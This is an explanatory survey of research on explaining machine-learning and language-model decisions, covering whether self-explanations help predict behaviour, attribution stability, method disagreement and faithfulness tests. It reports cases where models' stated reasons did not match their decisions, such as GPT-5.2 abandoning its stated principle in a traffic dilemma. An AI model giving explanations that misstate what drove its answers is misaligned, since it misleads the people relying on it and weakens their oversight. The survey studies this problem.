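| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

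Mayne and colleagues found that the normalized gain rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend with size among closed models. The gain varied more with the subject of the questions, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations made predictions on the dilemmas worse. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had a normalized gain of −30.4%.

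Some errors are unavoidable because a language model may answer the same question differently on another run. To estimate how many, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always predicts the model's most likely answer. For Qwen 3 32B, this predictor would have a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between the explanations' score and a perfect score.

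The gain also depended on the predictor. When Qwen 3 32B was the predictor, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%. With the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Without explanations, all five predictors expected the model's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% of the time with them. An explanation might reduce this error without giving the model's real reasons, since any text that makes the first answer look well supported could discourage a reader from expecting a different one.

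### Explanations written by another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanation has any special value by replacing it with one from a model in a different family. The second model had given the same answer to the same question, so its explanation supported the same conclusion, but that model had no access to the inner workings of the one whose behaviour the predictors were judging.

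In all five families, models' own explanations improved predictions more than other models' explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5, where the normalized gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models'.

One pair of explanations shows where such an advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had joined less than three years earlier, while Sonnet's emphasized her low salary in an entry-level job given her age and degree. When her record was altered to give her a longer time at the company and a postgraduate education, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they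 read its own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the normalized gain, depending on the model family, so most of the benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. A well-informed account of why someone might give an answer can help a reader predict what a similar model will answer next.

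### Explanations that mislead every predictor

For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading". Their definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before seeing the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct an error rather than caused one.

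The clearest case is a traffic dilemma. If the car continues, it hits a concrete barrier and kills the four men inside, who include two doctors and an executive. If it swerves, it kills four women with the same occupations who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that both options caused the same number of deaths and that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. In the altered version, the women are in the car and the men are on the crossing. By the same principle the car should still continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

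The men die under both of GPT-5.2's answers, so a rule of sparing the women would fit its behaviour better than the principle it stated. But two answers are too few to show that it follows such a rule. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each question, so the switch could also have been due to chance.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and its explanation gave her managerial job as the main reason. The model reversed its prediction for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed together, so we can't tell from this pair which one mattered. The case was not typical of the income questions, where misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne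 and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts and were not hiding a social bias.

### How the questions and the judge affect the result

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked both people and language models to predict what a model would do. Three language models answered questions from StrategyQA and explained their answers. StrategyQA is a collection of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require facts not stated in the question.

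Hong and Roth altered each question in seven ways. Three language models each wrote one set of altered questions, and the other four sets used fixed types of edit: replacing a key term with a related one, changing a word such as "all" to "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption. For example, one original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. In the altered version, someone had changed the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

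How much the explanations helped depended heavily on the type of edit. When GPT-4.1, the stronger of two model judges, read GPT-4's chains of thought, its accuracy rose by 23 percentage points for edits such as changing "all" to "some", but by only one point for added background facts. GPT-4.1 was already right 82% of the time on the questions with added facts, so the explanations could add little. Testing only one type of edit would therefore have made the same explanations look either very helpful or almost useless.

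Explanations helped the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than the stronger one, GPT-4.1. Chains of thought had no advantage over explanations given after the answer. They raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 30.2 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 14.9, compared with 31.5 and 15.6 points for explanations given after the answer. In tests on the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for the user were consistently better than chains of thought. The chains of thought were more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant reasons harder to find.

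These large gains arose partly because the judges in Hong and Roth's experiment could decline to predict, and a refusal counted as an error. For one set of questions about GPT-4, the weaker judge made a prediction in 57% of cases without the chain of thought and 91% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy when it predicted rose only from 84% to 88%. If that accuracy had stayed at 84%, making more predictions would still have produced about 29 points of the 33-point gain.

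People had to answer every time, and they gained much less. The 28 volunteers' accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct answers out of 700 (100 for each of seven question types), which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth also describe persuasive details that led people away from correct predictions. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

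The human results also cast some doubt on tests that use only language models as readers, because the model judges agreed with the people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps a language model predict may not help a person, so Mayne and colleagues' results need a similar test with human readers.

### Unusual behaviour in longer conversations

Questions with two possible answers and a short list of facts may also be unusually easy to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and other longer transcripts. An automated investigator edited the prompt and reran the model to find what had caused the behaviour.

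Gemma 3 27B described a small computer function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 runs, it wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's two settings were named "max" and "min", but "max", which was set to 10, wasn't the highest number the function could return. After the investigator renamed the settings "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 runs.

A predictor then read a conversation and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change the behaviour. Self-explanations from two Qwen models without additional training helped none of five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models on the results of earlier investigations. The new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. They helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from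 the positive results of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different.

They also tested self-knowledge by training two models on identical data about the behaviour of one of them. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, it should learn to predict itself better than the other model does, but neither model did. This result makes the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found less certain, but doesn't rule it out, because the tasks differ.

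Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools that read a model's activations, but none improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool's outputs contained an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Even accurate information about a model's internal state can therefore fail to improve predictions, because it doesn't show what would change the output. Karvonen and colleagues note that better tools, or access to the model's weights, might reveal how the prompt and the behaviour are connected.

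### What a correct prediction shows

Mayne and colleagues treat predictive gain as a measure of faithfulness. They reason that a faithful explanation reveals the criteria behind a decision, and someone who knows the criteria should predict better. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains language models to explain themselves, uses the same kind of test but calls explanations that pass it useful. In its example, a model truthfully explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but a safety auditor who knew it could predict which harmless requests the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would accept. Hong and Roth explicitly avoid concluding that an explanation is faithful because it improves predictions. They note that it can do so even if the model made it up after the decision.

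The step from prediction to faithfulness is doubtful because, even if every faithful explanation improved predictions, unfaithful ones could improve them too. Suppose the lender's letter said, "A loan officer read your file and approved you because your margin was at least 20," when a computer made the decision and no officer exists. The letter would still help applicants predict 96% of the lender's decisions, just as the short explanation does. Their success would show that the margin matters in roughly the way the letter describes, but it would not be evidence that the officer exists.

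An explanation can help an observer predict an output by giving it away, as "this review is clearly positive" does. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, by Hase, Zhang and colleagues, therefore adjusts the score for explanations that reveal the answer. Tests with altered inputs reduce the problem because the model writes its explanation before it receives the altered input, but a false explanation could still help an observer predict correctly.

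A correct prediction supports an explanation more strongly when rival explanations predict a different answer. In the traffic dilemma, the principle of not swerving and the rule of sparing the women both predict GPT-5.2's first answer. More dilemmas in which both predict the same answer would not show which one the model follows, even if the predictions were correct. The altered version, which exchanges the men and women, is useful because the two rules predict different answers. Such cases are therefore better for testing whether a stated reason is true, while cases from everyday use are better for estimating how often the explanation will predict the model's answers in practice.

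If an explanation clearly implies that a model will continue and the model repeatedly swerves, the explanation implied something false about the model's behaviour. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester must rule out random variation and the possibility that the reader misunderstood the explanation. An explanation's failure to improve predictions is weaker evidence against it, because the reader may have already known the answer or failed to find the relevant sentence in a long text.

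A model's explanation can also help people predict its later answers because both reflect what the model has learned about the subject. A model that has learned to associate short service with resignations may mention short service whenever someone asks about an employee, and may often rely on it too. Its explanation would be a good guide to its general tendencies, even if something else had decided the particular case. This would fit both of Mayne and colleagues' comparisons. Other models would have learned similar associations, so their explanations would help almost as much, but each model's own explanation would match its tendencies slightly better.

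How much an explanation improves readers' predictions directly measures its usefulness for the readers and questions tested. The improvement is also indirect evidence that the explanation is truthful about the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model's mechanism, because explanations that describe very different steps can lead to the same predictions. For example, an explanation that wrongly says a loan officer made a decision can still tell an applicant what margin to aim for, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to challenge the decision, because there is no officer to speak to.

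## Should similar cases get similar explanations?

Explanations need some stability because people often use them for cases other than the one described. An applicant who reads that a large debt led to a refusal may spend a year paying it off. This makes sense only if the debt would still be the main reason after small changes in the applicant's other details. People also need stability when they use explanations to check whether a lender treats them equally. If two neighbours with nearly the same finances receive different reasons, they can't tell whether the lender judged them by different standards or the explanation software described one standard in two ways.

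Researchers apply the word to four different comparisons. In the table, SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model and method | Two applicants whose incomes differ by £100 get different reasons |
| The random sample that the method draws | Model, input and method | Two runs of LIME on one application produce different lists |
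| The method | Model and input | LIME ranks income first and SHAP ranks debt first |
| The model | Input, output and method | After retraining, the lender makes the same decision for a new reason |

### Small changes in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the first formal measure for the first of these comparisons. Let e(x) be the list of feature scores that explains case x. The measure is

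L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ within a distance ε of x,

where ‖…‖ is ordinary straight-line length. A large L means that some small change near x alters the explanation a lot. Mathematicians call this a local Lipschitz constant.

Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 20, and an attribution scores each feature by what it adds to the margin compared with that average. An applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 20 gets the scores (5, 0). A second applicant has an income of 55.3 and a debt of 20.4, so the two inputs are √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 apart. The correct scores for the second applicant are (5.3, −0.4), which are also 0.5 away from the first applicant's scores, so the ratio of the distance between scores to the distance between inputs is 1. If a faulty method returned (2, 4) instead, the scores would be √(3² + 4²)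 = 5 apart and the ratio would be 10.

The correct attribution has a ratio of 1, not 0, because the credit for income has to rise when income does, so a lower ratio is not always better. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, and they use the measure only to compare methods.

Their experiments covered LIME, SHAP and five methods designed for neural networks. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In the most striking case, a search found an altered copy of a photograph of a bull mastiff that looks almost the same as the original to a human viewer. The classifier gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the copy, but the heat maps for the two pictures were very different. Methods that only query the model with altered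 inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than methods based on gradients, which use the network itself to calculate how its output responds to a tiny change in each feature.

### Which cases the model treats as similar

L counts two inputs as similar if their numbers are close, but a model may process close inputs in different ways. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, trained a small network on artificial data and made slight alterations to its inputs. The network put the altered copies in the same class as the originals, but its activations for some of them were far from the original's and closer to those typical of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should vary wherever the model's behaviour does. They therefore compare the change in the explanation with three different quantities:

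relative instability = the largest value of (relative change in explanation) / (change in input, activations or output score).

The search covers nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Changes in the explanation, the input and the activations are relative, while the change in output is the plain difference between the raw scores the network computes before it predicts a class.

Suppose a nearby input differs from the original by 1%, the activations differ by 25% and the explanation differs by 50%. The explanation changed 50 times as much as the input, which makes it look erratic, but only twice as much as the activations, which suggests that it partly followed a real change inside the network. Comparing it with the activations can understate the instability, though, since activations may change a lot without affecting the decision.

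Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on records about credit, bail and income, and found that none was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an input, was the most stable when they compared changes in the explanations with changes in the model's activations or outputs.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025), by Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, defines similarity partly by the model's output. An altered image counts as similar to the original if it is within a distance ρ of it and the network's raw score for the predicted class changes by at most δ. The stability measure is the average distance between the original's explanation and those of similar images. Random noise is a poor way to find such images. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the copies with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel and 85% of those with noise of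 up to 0.06. Kiourti and colleagues therefore trained an image generator for each original to produce copies that met their definition.

They wanted a measure that reveals weaknesses in the explanation method, not the network. To test theirs, they trained a good and a bad classifier on each of three image collections. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both classifiers, but an older measure based on distances between inputs did not. For one collection, the older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good classifier and fourth for the bad one.

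A consistent ranking doesn't show that the definition of similarity is right. The paper's examples set δ to 5. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's raw score divides the odds of that class by about 150. Few people would say that a classifier treats two images alike when its confidence differs that much.

SmoothGrad came second for stability in these tests but last in a check of whether features with high scores affect the output. Integrated Gradients was much less stable but did better in that check. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, which smooths the explanation whether or not the model behaves smoothly, so it may gain some of its stability by being less truthful.

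### Running the same method twice

SHAP needs the model's output with some features missing. A model can't run with gaps in its input, so SHAP fills them with values from other people's records, usually a random sample. A different sample can produce different scores for the same person. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, a model rejects Alice's loan application with high confidence. The first run of SHAP gives the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the three main factors, while the second gives her savings, her current account and her credit history.

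Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each person in four datasets, with samples of 100 records. For one type of neural network, the top factor kept its place in 96% to 97% of runs on two small datasets. On a larger set of credit records, two runs disagreed about the top factor 42.9% of the time. The straight-line distance between the scores did not reveal this instability, because small shifts can reorder features whose scores are close together. Explanations could also be unstable when the model's prediction was confident.

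One remedy is to replace the random sample with a few averages of similar records. Repeated runs then give much more similar results, but the factors they list may be wrong. Hwang and colleagues compared the results with explanations calculated from all the training records. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three factors differed by more than the paper's benchmark in 89% of comparisons when SHAP used averages, against 6% when it used ordinary random samples. The averages define a different comparison group, so SHAP consistently calculated a slightly different quantity.

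A reader who can't remove the randomness can at least find out how much of a ranking survives it. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method 50 times on one case and record how each feature's score varies. They then measure how far the scores of two features, with distributions p and q, overlap:

d = 1 − (∫ min(p, q)) / (∫ max(p, q)).

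The value of d is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair's d meets a threshold, which the paper sets at 0.9. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, two features meet this threshold when their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

Suppose that, over 50 runs, income has an average score of 0.50, debt 0.30 and postcode 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Income is at least four standard deviations ahead of the others, but debt and postcode are less than half a standard deviation apart. The explanation is therefore 2-stable, which means only that income reliably ranks above debt. Debt and postcode could still swap places in the next run. Conti and colleagues also describe a separate check for groups, in which every feature in the group must reliably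 rank above every feature outside it, whatever the order inside the group. Income alone passes that check, but income and debt together do not. Two tied features would pass if both were well ahead of all the others.

Conti and colleagues tested 50 cases from each of four datasets. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically the same scores every time. The apparent conflict with Hwang and colleagues' results may reflect a difference between the experiments. Hwang and colleagues drew new background records for each run, while Conti and colleagues describe using large numbers of samples and the same background data for LIME and SHAP. Holding a method's main source of randomness fixed can make the method look stable.

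If an explanation changes when only the random sample has changed, the model can't be the cause. The usual remedies are to use larger samples or to report how much the scores vary. But when two features matter equally, more runs won't settle their order, because neither order is correct and the method is wrong to rank one above the other.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all said that raw scores from different methods aren't comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

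The paper turns these habits into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that also have the same rank. If LIME lists income, debt and postcode, and SHAP lists debt, income and age, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Another measure is rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

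Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which contains records of American defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. Results for images depended on whether the methods scored patches of a picture or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, which scored patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. In a follow-up study, practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

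Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Suppose an applicant at the lender has an income of 50, which is average, and a debt of only 5. A gradient shows how much the margin would change if a feature rose by one, so it gives income a score of 1 and debt a score of −1. An attribution relative to the average gives income 0 and debt 15, because the applicant differs from the average only in having low debt. Both explanations are true, but they answer different questions, as did the two ways of assigning credit that Chen and colleagues applied to body mass index.

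*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that disagreement between methods is informative only if they calculate the same quantity. It recommends checking first whether the methods explain the same output using the same features, and then whether they treat missing features the same way. A single method's settings can matter just as much. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies models that detect floods in radar images, points out that what replaces a missing feature can strongly affect the result.

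The model and the data also contribute to disagreement between methods. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to correlated features and to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and searches for regions where explanations agree. At the lender, postcode interacts with the margin because the threshold depends on postcode. Splitting applicants into zone Z and everyone else removes this interaction, so methods that disagree about applicants as a whole may agree within each group.

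*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* treats strong disagreement between explanation methods as a warning sign but notes that methods can agree and all be wrong. For example, LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial inputs, so unrealistic inputs could distort both explanations in the same way. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are prone to different errors.

### The same prediction from different models

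Two models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four models based on decision trees and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, then compared the SHAP rankings for each pair of models, using only cases where all five gave the same answer. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear model. For predicting income from census records, SHAP ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest for one tree model, and education, sex and age highest for the linear model. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore have investigated the linear model and passed the tree model.

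Thackshanaramana calls this an "explanation lottery" and recommends sending cases to human review if the models' explanations disagree too much. But two models that agree on one answer may respond differently to a change in the input, and if they do, their explanations should differ too. The decision also came from only one of the models, so explanations of the others can't show that the explanation of that model is false.

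Even networks of the same design that give the same answer for the same input can differ in their top features. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting numbers, the order of the training data or another random part of training. They compared the top features of networks that agreed on an input. On tabular data, different starting numbers generally led to the least overlap, while on images the source of randomness made less difference. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap doesn't prove the networks work differently inside.

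This kind of instability often reflects real differences between the models. Someone who applies for a loan before and after the lender retrains its model might receive two different reasons for refusal, both true. The applicant could fairly object that the reasons depend on random numbers used in training, but that would be an objection to how the lender makes decisions. Repeating the old reason would only hide the problem.

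### When the explanation should change

Suppose the lender sends every applicant a letter that says "We considered your income and debt." L is 0 for every applicant, and the letter is the same on every run, but it doesn't explain why anyone got their decision. A more informative explanation can be perfectly stable and still be false. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a method could get the highest possible score on their measure by giving features arbitrary scores, as long as those scores differ from one another and never change.

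Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore combine two conditions, that similar cases get similar explanations and that distinct cases get distinct ones. They allow exceptions to the second condition, since different cases sometimes have the same explanation. The constant letter fails the second condition, as do heat maps that look nearly the same for two completely different predictions, an example they take from earlier work. Schuster and Boge compare outputs as well as inputs, because a method that meets only the first condition could hide a model's vulnerability to tiny changes. An explanation can meet both conditions and still be false. A method that always swapped the scores for income and debt could pass, although it would be wrong about nearly everyone.

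Stability and truthfulness can conflict at the boundary of zone Z. Two neighbours live on opposite sides of it, and both have a margin of 25. The lender approves the one outside the zone and refuses the other. If both letters stated that the lender requires a margin of 20, the explanations would be stable, but the letter to the refused neighbour would be false. The letters should differ sharply even though the applications are almost the same. Agarwal and colleagues' measures would exclude this pair, because they only compare cases with the same predicted class.

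Similar cases can need different explanations even when they get the same output. Suppose both neighbours have a margin of 35, so the lender approves both. The one outside zone Z could borrow another 10 elsewhere and still qualify, but the one inside could not.

To find out whether a difference comes from the explanations or the model, a tester can make the same changes to both applications and compare the decisions. Raising each neighbour's debt by 10 would reveal the different thresholds, which would justify different explanations. If the model responded to every relevant change in the same way for both applications, but one letter gave income as the most important factor and the other gave postcode, at least one letter would be misleading. The tester might miss the change that matters, as with any test on a sample of inputs. The test also covers only claims about the model's behaviour.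 If the letters described its internal steps, the tester would have to compare those steps too.

Some models are themselves unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, which matters for some pictures but not for others, and ask whether an explanation should include the noise. An engineer looking for faults needs to know about it, while a scientist studying the objects in the pictures may prefer an explanation limited to the features the classifier uses consistently. The scientist's explanation is more stable because it omits the noise. It is truthful if it is presented as an account of the consistent features, but not if readers take it to cover everything that affected the classification of a particular picture.

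The omitted part may matter most to someone who suspects unequal treatment. If the neighbours with margins of 25 compare truthful letters, they will find that the lender applies a stricter threshold in zone Z. A method that smoothed out the difference would remove their evidence. Evidence could be lost in the same way in the traffic dilemma, where GPT-5.2 dropped its stated principle. If it had cited that principle again after swerving, its explanations would have matched, but the second would have been false.

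## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the model?

An explanation can be stable and help people predict a model's outputs, yet still describe the model falsely. To test an explanation, one has to work out what the model would do if it were true, and then check. Inputs and outputs are enough to test claims about behaviour, but testing claims about mechanism also requires examining the model's internals and usually changing them.

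A model's behaviour is easier to test than that of most natural systems. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a tester can run a model on two versions of the same patient's record. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, names three conditions for this: the model stays fixed during the test, its outputs involve no random sampling, and the tester can query it at little or no cost. The tester can then change any feature and see the effect directly.

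### Removing features and keeping them

Many tests remove parts of the input. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability of "yes", and let R be the set of features that an explanation names. Two measures apply to such a list:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency should be low, because the named features alone should keep the score up, and comprehensiveness should be high, because the score should fall without them.

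For an input with d features, the numbers in a feature attribution, φ₁ to φ_d, can also predict how far the score will fall after a particular change. If the tester subtracts amounts I₁ to I_d from the features, the predicted fall is φ·I = φ₁I₁ + … + φ_dI_d, and

infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over the changes I that the tester makes.

Lower infidelity is better.

Suppose a model answers "yes" if a message contains word a or word b. The score is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". One message contains both words, and an explanation names only a. If the tester keeps only a, the model still answers "yes", so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect. If the tester removes only a, the model still answers "yes" because b remains, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is the worst possible result on that measure. An explanation that names both words is perfect on both measures.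 If the model needed both words to answer "yes", naming only a would do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency.

Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes, so the ranking of two explanations can reverse even when the model and the formula stay the same. If the tester removes one of the two words at a time, the answer never changes. An attribution of 0 to each word then has an infidelity of 0, although these are the only words that matter, and an attribution of 0.5 to each has an infidelity of 0.25. If the tester also removes both words together, as often as each word alone, the infidelity of the 0 attributions rises to 1/3, because they fail to predict that the answer becomes "no". The infidelity of the 0.5 attributions falls to 1/6.

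### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues proved that these three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features. The model's score is 20 when all four are present, and removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three attributions and use each one's two highest-scoring features as its list.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Features listed | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
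|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution does best on each measure. The one in the top row exactly matches the effect of removing each feature on its own, but its two main features by themselves give a score of only 1 out of 20. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so erratic behaviour by the model doesn't explain this discrepancy.

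Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight such measures in a common form to show where they differ. The designer of a measure must choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as agreement between the explanation and the model, and how to combine the results into one number. Five of the eight illustrate these choices.

| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts as agreement | How results combine |
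|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any chosen set of changes | The predicted fall in the score is close to the actual fall | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Larger total attributions go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features altered in stages | The score falls | Average over stages |
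| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |

How one combines the results can matter as much as the inputs. For example, doubling every number in an accurate attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but makes the infidelity much worse.

Shanklin and colleagues think measures of faithfulness conflict mainly because their designers require an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but this requirement doesn't settle what the claim is. They consider this a bigger problem than rival ideas of faithfulness or imperfect instruments. For example, a list containing only word a could mean that the answer depended on a or that a was enough for it, and the list is true on only one of these readings. The purpose of the explanation has to settle which reading applies, as Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with American credit notices. They want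 testers to report their choices and the reasons for them.

This account is convincing for bare lists and scores, which leave a lot unstated. It also suggests a remedy, which is to give explanations as sentences that have only one reading and that a tester can check, such as "the model would have answered 'yes' with word a alone". Without such a sentence, a company could pick whichever measure makes its explanations look best.

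The account may make researchers look more united than they are. Shanklin and colleagues' common form covers only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. They mention a rival view, that an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it, but their form excludes measures of that kind. They limit their conclusion to the measures they studied.

An explanation can be faithful to the model or to the world, and Watson points out that "fidelity" can mean either. In his example, a model diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease. Lowering the heart rate in Jack's record changes the model's diagnosis, but in Jack's body heart rate may only be a sign of some hidden process. Watson argues that the long dispute over whether attributions should respect correlations between features, as in the two ways of crediting body mass index, disappears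 once both sides say which kind of fidelity they mean. Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity measure only fidelity to the model.

Even as tests of the model, they can mislead if the altered inputs are as unrealistic as Burger's noisy census records. In an example that Watson repeats, a tester who shuffles pregnancy status between records creates records of pregnant men. If the model's predictions then go wrong, pregnancy will look important even if it has nothing to do with the outcome. Deleting words from a sentence can similarly produce results that are true of how the model handles broken sentences but may not hold for ordinary ones.

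### Randomizing the weights

Watson also complains that most explanation methods never undergo a test they would probably fail if they were wrong. He takes this standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test had a good chance of exposing flaws in the claim.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential test for heat maps that are meant to mark the parts of a picture that matter to an image classifier. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and drew the heat maps again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that reflects that learning should change. Some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, still produced maps that looked much the same. These maps mostly traced the edges of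 objects, which makes them look sensible to a viewer, but the edges are in the picture whether or not the network has learned anything.

The test can show that a method's maps don't depend on what the network learned, but passing it doesn't show that the maps are correct. For example, a method that reversed the sign of every correct score would pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights did.

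### A rule and a lookup table

Suppose the lender has two programs that give the same decision on every application. One subtracts debt from income and compares the result with the threshold for the applicant's postcode. The other looks up the decision in a table that lists every possible application. The table has about two million rows if incomes and debts are whole thousands from 0 to 200 and there are 50 postcode zones.

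The two programs give the same output for every input, so "With a debt of 25 you would have got the loan" is true of both or of neither. But "The program subtracts your debt from your income" is true only of the one that does the arithmetic. Fidelity, infidelity and every other measure based only on inputs and outputs must give this second explanation the same score for both programs. More data could distinguish the pairs of models that Shakhovska and colleagues constructed, which differed on untested inputs, but it can't distinguish these two programs.

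The difference still matters to someone who maintains the program. To lower the threshold from 20 to 15, an engineer changes one number in the program that calculates, but thousands of rows in the table. An error in one row would affect only one type of applicant, while an error in the subtraction could affect all applicants.

A large language model can't be a complete lookup table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten pieces, far too many to store. But a model could memorize common cases and use rules for the rest, so any particular answer could still come from either.

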